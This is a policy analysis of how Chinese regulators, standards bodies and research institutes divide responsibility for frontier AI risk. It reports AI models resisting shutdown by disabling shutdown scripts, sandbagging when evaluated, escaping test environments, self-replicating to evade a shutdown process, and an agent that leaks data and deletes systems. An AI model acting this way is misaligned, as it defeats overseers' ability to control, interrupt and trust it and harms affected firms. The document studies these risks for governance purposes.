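The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the only one of these bodies that can detain people. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a person who breaks into a network, or supplies a tool made for doing so, faces up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan, even when the act is not a crime. The law then bans offenders from cybersecurity jobs for five years, or for life after a criminal penalty. Network operators must give the police technical help with investigations. If foreigners cause severe damage, the MPS can join in freezing their assets.

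The MPS also has a preventive role through the graded protection scheme, which CSET translates as the "ranked cybersecurity protection system". The scheme is older than the CAC. A 1994 State Council regulation put the MPS in charge of protecting computer systems and called for grades of protection, and the Cybersecurity Law later required every network operator to follow the scheme.

An operator first assesses how much harm would result if someone damaged its system. At level 1, damage would harm only individuals and organisations. Level 2 covers severe harm to them or a threat to public order. From level 3, damage may threaten national security, and at level 5 that threat would be exceptionally severe. Operators register systems at level 2 or above with the local police, and an approved evaluator must test level 3 systems at least once a year. All operators must name a responsible person,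 defend against intrusion, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data.

In August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) issued new rules for cybersecurity inspections. Police can now inspect online, remotely or on site, and may use penetration testing, in which inspectors try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, according to USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security* (2026). The rules replaced a 2018 version and cover data processing, personal information and algorithms more explicitly, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026).

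The police and the CAC overlap most here. The CAC registers algorithms, and the police can now inspect them. For critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport networks, the law requires extra protection beyond the graded scheme. The CAC, however, coordinates the spot checks and emergency drills for this infrastructure and organises the national security review of equipment purchases. A power company with an AI system could therefore answer to the police, the CAC and its own sector's regulator for the same computers.

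Neither agency's network powers depend on how capable a model is. Graded protection is based on the harm that would result if an outsider damaged the system, not the harm the system might do to others. A developer could keep a model with dangerous hacking skills on well-defended servers, register them at the correct level, and comply fully with the scheme. Those defenses would still make the model harder to steal.

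### An agent that leaks data and damages systems

Suppose a Chinese software company sells an AI agent for office work to the public, and a freight firm lets it manage files and accounts. While carrying out an ordinary instruction, the agent copies the firm's customer database to an outside server and deletes part of the booking system, though nobody hacked it or told it to do either.

Both companies count as network operators because the law's definition covers network owners and network service providers. They must start their emergency plans and report the incident, and the freight firm must tell its customers about the leak. Under incident reporting measures from late 2025, a company with a larger incident must notify the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. If the freight firm were critical infrastructure, it would have to notify the police and its sector regulator within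 one hour.

The CAC would probably investigate the leak, since personal data is its field. If the database counted as "important data", more agencies would be involved. The CAC announced in June 2026 that it would set up a joint mechanism with the telecoms and police authorities to guide and supervise risk assessments of such data. Each sector's regulator can also check the companies in its field. The police would investigate whether a person was behind the file deletion. The criminal offence of damaging a computer system requires intent, so if there was no intruder or malicious employee, they might find nobody to charge. They could still examine whether the freight firm had met its graded protection duties.

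Several agencies could issue a fine. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the "relevant main oversight departments" impose fines of 500,000 to 2 million yuan for a large-scale leak caused by poor security. The privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. The Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine against the same company for the same act, under whichever provision sets the higher amount. The software company could face a separate penalty if it knew of the defect and failed to fix or report it.

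The authorities can suspend the agent under some of these rules but not others. The generative AI measures allow suspension if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious, and again leave the decision to the "relevant departments". The data and privacy laws allow it after a serious leak. The companion measures contain a detailed procedure but would not apply, because they exclude work assistants. The Cybersecurity Law's article on poor network protection provides for correction orders, warnings and fines, but not suspension, whereas its article on forbidden information allows the authorities to shut down the whole website.

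In practice the CAC would most likely take the lead, because the leak is the clearest violation and the agency can reach the product through the app stores. It is less clear who would have to find out why the AI agent behaved as it did. Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law requires an investigation of any incident but does not name the investigator. Under the generative AI measures, officials can make a provider explain its training data and algorithms, but no department is required to ask for this explanation. The policy framework on AI agents that the CAC, NDRC and MIIT published in May 2026 does not change the penalties in these laws.

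If the freight firm had built the agent for its own staff, the generative AI measures would not apply, but the network, data and privacy laws would still cover the damage and the leak.

### Loss of control and weapons misuse

For cyberattacks, the CAC must coordinate emergency planning and release official warnings, and the police must deal with attackers. An attack or a vulnerable network triggers these duties, but a model that makes attacks easier does not. The ban on supplying hacking tools covers programs "specifically used" for intrusion, so it might apply to a model tuned for break-ins but probably not to a general model that is good at them.

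Neither the generative AI measures nor the Cybersecurity Law mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The measures forbid content that promotes terrorism and require providers to act on and report any illegal use they discover. A chatbot that gave out instructions for making a nerve agent would very likely break these rules. But the rules treat such instructions like any other illegal content, and do not require any department to check beforehand whether a model could produce them.

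The binding texts contain even less on loss of control. The ethics review measures may require outside experts to review some highly autonomous systems, and the CAC can demand an assessment of a companion service that might threaten national security. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law covers AI risk in general, but makes the state as a whole responsible for it. None of these provisions gives a named national body the duty to prevent, detect or stop a loss of control.

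This also affects accountability. Article 74 of the same law provides for disciplinary action against officials who neglect their duties. A CAC official could be disciplined for ignoring a data leak. If a developer lost control of a model, investigators would first have to show that an official had a duty to watch for this.

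## The view that the CAC already owns frontier risk

The main binding rules do not name a body that must prevent a loss of control over AI, so anyone who thinks the CAC already has that job must point to what it does in practice. The State Council's 2014 notice did not mention algorithms either, but the CAC acquired authority over them by regulating them before anyone else did. On this view, it is now acquiring authority over frontier risk in the same way.

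### What the CAC has to work with

The CAC already has powers and institutions that a rival agency would have to build or borrow. It leads on the binding rules for public AI services and decides, through the filing system, whether a chatbot may launch. It also guides the standards committee, TC260, and controls the emergency response centre, CNCERT.

Together these give the CAC most of what an owner needs. The rules and the filing system give it power over companies and let it see their models before release. TC260 and CNCERT add technical skill, including that of the companies and institutes that work with them. Accountability is harder to show, but the CAC has a superior who could demand an explanation. Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs the Party commission that the CAC serves, a post Xi used to hold. Sheehan calls this "a quite direct line to real power".

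CNCERT normally collects reports of network attacks and software flaws, issues warnings and coordinates the technical response. It could therefore be useful if an AI system escaped. On a network, an AI agent breaking into other people's computers looks much like a human hacker, so CNCERT might be among the first to notice it. But CNCERT would probably not see a model misbehaving inside a developer's test environment unless the developer reported it.

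For most of the past five years, the CAC concentrated on content. According to Sheehan, the agency and the bodies under it have expanded their work over roughly the last two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. The April 2026 measures on AI companions are the clearest example of this expansion in binding law. The launch check is the hardest of the four for outsiders to judge, because its reach depends on which standards the testers apply.

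The CAC also brings together experts who worry about catastrophe. It organises the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 an expert programme published a report on AI risks to international security and human survival. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, which proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the report might influence the CAC. It also noted that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety, so the concern seemed to come from the experts rather than from political leaders.

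### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best evidence that the CAC's interests now extend well beyond content. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Xi announced that initiative, a set of principles for international cooperation, in 2023. TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026, both during China's annual cybersecurity week.

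Version 2.0 expanded the 2024 text's warning about loss of control, adding that the danger might begin with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in a system's intelligence, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC's website then published a commentary on the change by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to China Daily, Wang called it a "major leap" in the logic of governance and said the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

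Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework both include the risk that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 also called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 repeats that call. TC260 has therefore gone further than the generative AI measures and the Cybersecurity Law, neither of which mentions these weapons.

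Risk grading has developed more gradually. Version 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems, while version 2.0 set out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors in its principles and has a three-page appendix on grading.

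The second factor could matter a great deal for frontier risk, because a grade that rises with a model's intelligence could bring a very capable model under stricter controls even if it had few users and produced no forbidden content. The police ministry's graded protection scheme does not take capability into account. SESEC reports that TC260 is drafting a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. If that standard keeps the factor, and regulators use it, China would have a rule that depends on how capable a model is.

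Version 2.0 was also more practical than version 1.0. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 safety measures for development, deployment, operation and use. These include ways to return a model to an earlier version. The technical countermeasures include kill switches, which let people shut a system down.

It is less clear whose views the framework represents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat version 2.0 as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers see AI risks. They found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's usual focus on content. These experts may influence the CAC, but their concern does not show that it has accepted responsibility for the risks.

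### Loss of control in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It worked under CAC guidance, as with earlier versions, but with different drafting partners. CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement that Geopolitechs reproduced. For version 3.0, the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technical Support Centre. It also mentions other, unnamed institutes and companies, which may include CNCERT. Either way, the CAC can draw on more than one technical body.

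The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It warns that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It raises the possibility, without predicting it, that the speed and direction of this process could exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

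Principle 1.5 is still headed with preventing loss of control, and it now mentions agents whose behaviour gets out of hand. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI "always" stays under human control. Much of this wording comes from Xi, who called for the same four measures in a speech that July, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). TC260 adopted his language as a governing principle within two months, but the principle does not specify who should build the monitoring or run the emergency response.

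The most striking entry in TC260's list of faults in AI models is that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security controls. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The framework groups these behaviours with the familiar problem of hallucination. It still lists escape from human control as a wider, derivative risk, but it treats some of the warning signs as defects in models that exist today.

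A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports. When told to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse or concealed their actions. Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, though TC260 does not name a company.

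TC260, the CAC's own standards committee, concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust its safety evaluation. The CAC's main contact with a model comes before launch. If the model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, a good result may not show how it will behave afterwards. The committee has therefore identified a serious weakness in relying on the launch check alone.

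The framework's entries on network security also say that AI lets people order complex cyberattacks in ordinary language and could help them build autonomous cyberweapons, while defences based on known attack patterns may stop working. A separate entry covers attacks that nobody ordered, in which an agent with a legitimate task might break the rules, plan an attack and carry it out, in severe cases causing a large security incident without warning. Another box reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations by themselves, escaped the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

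TC260 describes one form of AI escape as a cyberattack, which helps the case for the CAC more than the broad language about human survival does. No agency had a traditional mandate for an AI that escapes its developers' control, but the CAC coordinates cybersecurity and controls the national emergency centre, so it already has staff and powers to deal with cyberattacks. A model that deceived its developers without using an outside network would be harder to fit within the CAC's cybersecurity role.

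There is also a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents, which is about nine pages long, three times the length of the one on grading. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the attention to agents was the main difference from the earlier versions. Wen pointed out that an agent's actions online can now cause harm in the physical world.

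None of this clearly makes the CAC responsible. The framework's chapter on governance opens with section 4.1, on "top-level design", which would be an obvious place to name a lead agency. According to a report from the state broadcaster, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), "government departments" improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment, while companies build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. The report does not single out any department. Section 4.1 itself may still name one, since the report is only a summary, but the principles also refer to government supervision only in general terms, while giving distinct responsibilities to developers, service providers and users.

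### How a framework entry becomes a standard

A risk in the framework has practical consequences only if it becomes a requirement that testers can check. TC260's AI Safety/Security Working Group (WG9) is responsible for much of that work. Sheehan expects this new group to become important in how the party-state understands and handles frontier risk, and says the 2025 framework is already the roadmap for batches of new standards.

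More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended WG9's second plenary meeting of 2026, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). They discussed 16 proposed national standards. Concordia AI, which works on extreme risks, is a member of WG9. The CAC guides TC260, but the committee formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China.

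AI agents illustrate this process. TC260's work plan for 2026 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards. The committee then published a 90-page study of how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. The study identified 11 threats, suggested measures against them and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The proposals include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely and classifying their uses. aisafetychina thinks the first will probably be a basic security framework for agents.

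Most Chinese national standards are voluntary when published, but they become difficult to avoid once a regulator tests companies against them, as the CAC does in its launch check. Others are mandatory from the start, such as the standard on labelling methods that took effect in September 2025 alongside the measures on labelling AI-generated content. TC260's work can therefore become binding without a new law, and the CAC influences both how a standard is written and how it is later used.

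For now, the work on agents mostly addresses less dramatic problems than the framework's worst cases. The 90-page study focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control. But the CAC's standards system seems closer to dealing with an office agent that leaks a database than with a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown.

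### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

Without waiting for these standards, the CAC published guidelines on agents with the NDRC and MIIT in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. AsiaOne reported that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system flaws.

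These are the closest the CAC has come to telling developers how to handle an agent that gets out of control. They cover agents in general, so they could apply to work assistants, which the measures on AI companions exclude. "Operational" loss of control is narrower than an AI competing with humanity for power, but a developer that could reliably detect and stop the first would be better prepared for the second.

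The guidelines are a policy framework and do not change the penalties in existing law, although AsiaOne describes their contents as requirements. A developer that ignored them would face punishment only if it also broke the rules on cybersecurity, data, privacy or generative AI. The signatures also leave open who owns frontier risk. The CAC signed the document with the economic planner and the industry ministry, but the police, who would investigate a serious break-in, did not sign it.

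### Sheehan's judgement on testing

In mid-May 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Trump, China and the United States announced that they would start a government dialogue on AI. In a guide to the officials the American side might ask to meet, Sheehan judged the CAC and its subordinate bodies the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing, evaluation and standards for frontier models.

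This is good evidence that the CAC has more relevant experience than other regulators. An American official who wanted to know how China tests a model would learn more from the CAC and TC260 than from a ministry that mainly funds research.

Sheehan's recommendation of the CAC is weaker evidence that it owns frontier risk. Sheehan was choosing the best available partner for one subject, and recommended the NDRC for a broad conversation about AI policy and MOST for one about the long-term direction of the science. Sheehan thinks the CAC could lead a working group on testing but would be unlikely to lead the whole delegation. The CAC concentrates on the Party, ideology and domestic affairs, and seems to have little experience of discussing technical regulation with foreign officials. The Chinese readout of the previous US-China dialogue on AI, in 2024, listed the CAC fourth, after the foreign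 ministry, MOST and the NDRC.

### A voluntary framework as a yardstick

The main objection is that most of this evidence comes from non-binding documents. TC260 can describe a model that refuses to shut down, but a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule. Other TC260 guidance is also non-binding. In May 2026 the committee published ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, covering subjects such as personal information, automated decisions and content labels. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* describes them as a general reference that creates no new rules.

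Wen accepts that the framework is voluntary but thinks companies have good reason to follow it. In a television interview published in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Following it should also help a company win its users' trust. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) makes the same argument in English and calls the framework a benchmark.

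A yardstick can matter in China because regulators can hold up a chatbot's registration. A developer has little to gain from arguing that a safety measure was optional when the official who wants to see it may also control the launch. But Wen, a legal scholar, was explaining what regulators can do, and gave no case in which they had used the framework to reject or suspend a model because of a frontier risk. The CAC also has no public launch to delay if a company keeps a powerful model for its own use.

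Supporters can also reply that guidance in China often becomes binding later. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was using TC260 and the annual framework to keep its influence while it held back from new binding rules on AI. The agency has since issued such rules, including the measures on companions. The framework is therefore useful evidence of where Chinese regulation may go next, especially now that its entries are feeding into standards.

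The CAC would still need enough skill to enforce stricter rules. In the broadcaster's report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the data and technical centre that helped to draft version 3.0, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Wang also wanted better coordination on AI risks that span fields such as data security and privacy. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a fuller system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang's remarks suggest that important parts of such a system are still missing, and they carry extra weight because Wang works within the CAC's organisation.

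Binding standards would also leave a gap in accountability. Under such standards, a developer could face a penalty if its model disabled its own shutdown script, but a CAC official who had never asked for a shutdown test might still have breached no duty.

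## The view that no Chinese body owns frontier risk

Making the CAC answerable for frontier risk would help only if it could do the job, and the Asia Society doubts that any Chinese agency can at present. In a 2026 briefing, it argues that the institutes best able to evaluate AI models have no power over developers, while the agencies that do have power lack the ability to evaluate the models. It finds a similar "expertise-authority gap" in Washington.

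### The argument and its standard

The argument makes three claims:

- China has institutes that can test frontier models, but they cannot order a developer to do anything.
- The ministries and the CAC can give orders, but they lack the specialists to judge what a frontier model can do.
- Little connects the two groups. The institutes don't appear to have the links with the police, or with experts in cybersecurity and biosecurity, that they would need to test models under classified conditions.

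The Asia Society concludes that no single Chinese body both specialises in frontier risk and has authority across the fields that risk affects, which include online information, industry, research, policing, intelligence and the military. Many institutions can claim a role, so it remains unclear which of them owns the risk.

Authority over all those fields is a demanding requirement. The FAA, for example, owns the safety of civil flight without commanding the air force. The Asia Society set this requirement because it wanted to know who in Beijing could negotiate with Washington and carry out an agreement, which takes diplomatic standing and access to top leaders. A domestic regulator would need much less of both to prevent an accident at an AI company. China might therefore have an owner for frontier risk even if it lacks a good negotiating partner, unless the claims about skill and power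 are correct.

### What the evaluators have tested

At least four institutions outside the CAC evaluate models for severe risks. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry (MIIT), is the closest to government. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. When non-experts asked the models for attack programs in ordinary language, they got working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT is less concerned about loss of control. In its November 2025 report, it gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it judged the danger very severe but unlikely to arise soon. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

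Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, covers more of the frontier. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning and call for stronger safeguards. The laboratory applied the framework to recent models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. According to its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), no model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

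A second version of the framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adapts it to models that anyone can download. Developers cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so this version calls for more cautious limits before release. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, one of the companies whose models it covers.

In February 2026 the laboratory updated its tests in five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks. For cyberattack, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave each model hacking tools and asked it to break into 32 simulated environments. Each environment hid a piece of text that the model could reach only by breaking in. A model had five attempts, and one success was enough. There were four kinds of environment:

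- 17 had a single vulnerable machine (20 per cent of the final score).
- Seven had several machines, some of which might be secure (30 per cent).
- Five required the model to use one compromised machine to reach the next (30 per cent).
- Three put a firewall of the kind that real websites use in front of the target (20 per cent).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. No model completed the longest chain of break-ins. The paper's text says that no model got past a firewall, but its results table credits three models, including Claude and GPT-5.2, with one success each. Without that credit, Claude would score about 0.27 and GPT-5.2 about 0.21, still ahead of Qwen3-max.

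The laboratory's self-replication test is closer to loss of control. Researchers told an AI agent to keep its service running on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate copy that the process did not reach. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B often made more copies, but always where the process could shut them down. The models were already old by February 2026. The instructions also gave the agent a reason to copy itself, so the test is better evidence of ability than of any tendency to escape.

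The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025 and directed by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works as a kind of safety institute for the city of Beijing. It tests what models say they would do. For *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its researchers gave 22 models written scenarios about catastrophic risks, such as resisting shutdown, self-replication and helping someone build a weapon. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers and reported the percentage it rated unsafe.

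The table shows the eight models that both institutes tested, although the exact versions sometimes differ.

| Model | Developer | Cyberattack score, 0 to 1 (Liu and colleagues) | Unsafe answers on catastrophic risks, average (Tong and colleagues) | Unsafe answers on loss of control and power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 | 15.4% | 0.0% |
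| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 | 43.2% | 48.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 | 67.5% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.AI | 0.166 | 50.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 | 29.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.063 | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.012 | 30.5% | 3.3% |

The two models best at carrying out attacks gave the fewest unsafe answers. The four Chinese models were less capable attackers but gave unsafe answers much more often. This may not last, since Moonshot's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 51.5 to 26.9 per cent with its next model, Kimi K2.5.

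The Beijing figures need some caution because a model's answer about an imagined situation may not predict what it would do with real tools. GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the 22 models tested, so it graded its own answers, though it still judged 61 per cent of them unsafe. But the tests address several of the dangers in TC260's framework, so China has researchers who know how to look for them.

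Less is public about the Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed research centre. It has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, count it among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial safety evaluation, but add that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. In 2025 the United States restricted American exports to the academy by putting it on the Entity List, which would make it an awkward partner for talks with Washington.

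These results go out of date quickly. The Shanghai tests covered models available by the end of January 2026. By September, TC260 was citing reports of advanced models that completed multi-step attack simulations on their own. A body that owned frontier risk would have to test important new models as they appeared, rather than publish a study every few months.

### What happens after a bad result

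CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and offered certificates afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also omits model names from most of its published results, so customers may not learn which models it considers dangerous.

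The Shanghai and Beijing institutes name the models they test. But they can test only what a developer has released or agrees to show them, and China's main binding AI rules do not require the developer to respond to the results. Under those rules, ByteDance could leave its Doubao model unchanged even after reading that it gave unsafe answers to 93 per cent of the loss-of-control scenarios.

CAICT is a partial exception because it answers to MIIT, which co-signs the CAC's rules and can order some services to stop. CAICT also works with an industry alliance that MIIT guides. Singer and colleagues report that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments through the alliance. CAICT can therefore take a worrying result directly to a ministry with some power to act on it. Even so, neither ChinAI nor AI Safety in China mentions any order to fix or withdraw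 the two high-risk coding models.

Regulatory pressure seems to matter a good deal to Chinese developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that they generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. If so, they have little reason to act on an institute's findings until a regulator tells them to. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who studies AI governance, has said that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang said the system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

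The Asia Society's first claim therefore holds up well. The institutes can find problems, but they rely on others to decide whether those problems matter.

### What the regulators can do themselves

The claim that the powerful agencies lack skill is too broad, because at least some of them already have expertise relevant to cyberattacks. The Asia Society itself describes the police ministry and the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, as strong centres of cyber expertise. Sheehan says the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities.

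The claim is more convincing for loss of control and for biological and chemical weapons. The published tests in these areas come from research institutes, and the other ministries do not seem well suited to running such tests. The NDRC is mainly an economic planner, and the foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts.

September 2026 remarks by Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's own data and technical centre, support the claim that routine testing and coordination across fields still need work. 央广网 also quotes Wang as saying that cross-field risks need more specific compliance requirements and better technical tools.

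Wang did not mention loss of control or weapons, so the remarks are only indirect evidence about frontier risk. But the CAC has regulated data for years. If it still lacks routine tests for poisoned training data, it probably has none for a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, because that is much harder to detect.

The best defense of the CAC is that it can commission the expertise, as it did from CAICT's alliance before regulating recommendation algorithms. It can also turn to TC260 and CNCERT, and it is adding to their expertise. Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports that in March 2026 TC260 began recruiting members for its new working group on AI safety standards.

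Some of the independent evaluators already work with bodies close to the CAC. Zeng Yi co-led the November 2026 report of an expert programme at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, and several CAICT staff contributed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had institutions relatively well prepared for frontier risk but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report represents only its writers' views, but the CAC could easily consult people who understand frontier risk.

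Other testing capacity is growing. An institute under MIIT is building a model safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, and Beijing opened a data and AI security testing centre in March 2026.

A regulator that relies on outside experts still needs enough knowledge of its own to ask for the right test and to notice when the answer is poor. The CAC could repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing if it relied on companies to test their own models, though the danger would be smaller if an independent institute did the testing.

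### Why China's safety institute does no testing

In 2024 China had a chance to put expertise and authority in one body. The United States would host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a new group of governments, in November, and China wanted to be included. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts said China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese scientists and policy experts who worried about AI safety began urging the government to create one.

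Party leaders gave some support in July 2024, when the Third Plenum of the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Its decision did not specify the risks or mention an institute. Over the following months, several groups seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites set up in the name of a Chinese safety institute. Zeng, who would later lead the Beijing institute, showed a slide about a national research network during a speech at the United Nations in September.

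Sheehan was told that government departments were also competing to own the new body, but does not name them. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the CAC wanted the job or who opposed it.

The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and calls it a network, which is more accurate than "association" because its members keep their separate identities and continue their own work. They include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and a second MIIT think tank that specialises in industrial development.

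CnAISDA represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It has no legal power over developers and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English. By comparison, Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

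A network suited the leadership because it avoided a choice between the rival institutions and left open the option of giving one of them the testing job later. It also avoided new safety requirements that might have slowed Chinese developers when the leadership wanted AI to help economic growth. The design was not unusual, since Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations.

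DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the network as a way for China to take part in global AI safety discussions after its exclusion from the international group. That purpose may explain even more of the network's design, since China can send experts to meetings without giving them a laboratory. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* compares the network with the Third Plenum's call for supervision and describes it as more of a platform for engagement.

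It is also unclear whom CnAISDA answers to. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, said its founders had government support, but it is not formally part of the government. Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC, the economic planner. If so, even this attempt to organise China's safety experts left them separate from the main regulator, the CAC, which controls the check before release.

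CnAISDA is good evidence that the leadership chose not to create a new owner of frontier risk in 2025. It is weaker evidence on whether an existing agency could become the owner. The Asia Society hopes that talks with Washington will push China to concentrate frontier testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group real power.

### Which conditions of ownership are missing

The evaluators have expertise, but they can't stop a model and have access only to what developers release or submit. The CAC can see models before launch and has power over public services, but it appears to lack enough in-house expertise to judge the most severe risks. This is probably the easiest part of the gap to fix, because the experts exist and some already work with the CAC.

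Duty and accountability are harder to supply, because neither the evaluators nor the CAC has a duty to manage frontier risk as a whole or is accountable for it. The CAC could ask Shanghai AI Laboratory to run its self-replication test on every major new model, but no law requires it to. If one of those models later escaped, the laboratory could truthfully say that it had no power to stop the release, and the CAC could say that it was never responsible for testing for escape.

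The United States has a similar gap, because its June 2026 executive order gives the government early access to frontier models only if developers agree.

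## The view that the Party leadership owns it, above the ministries

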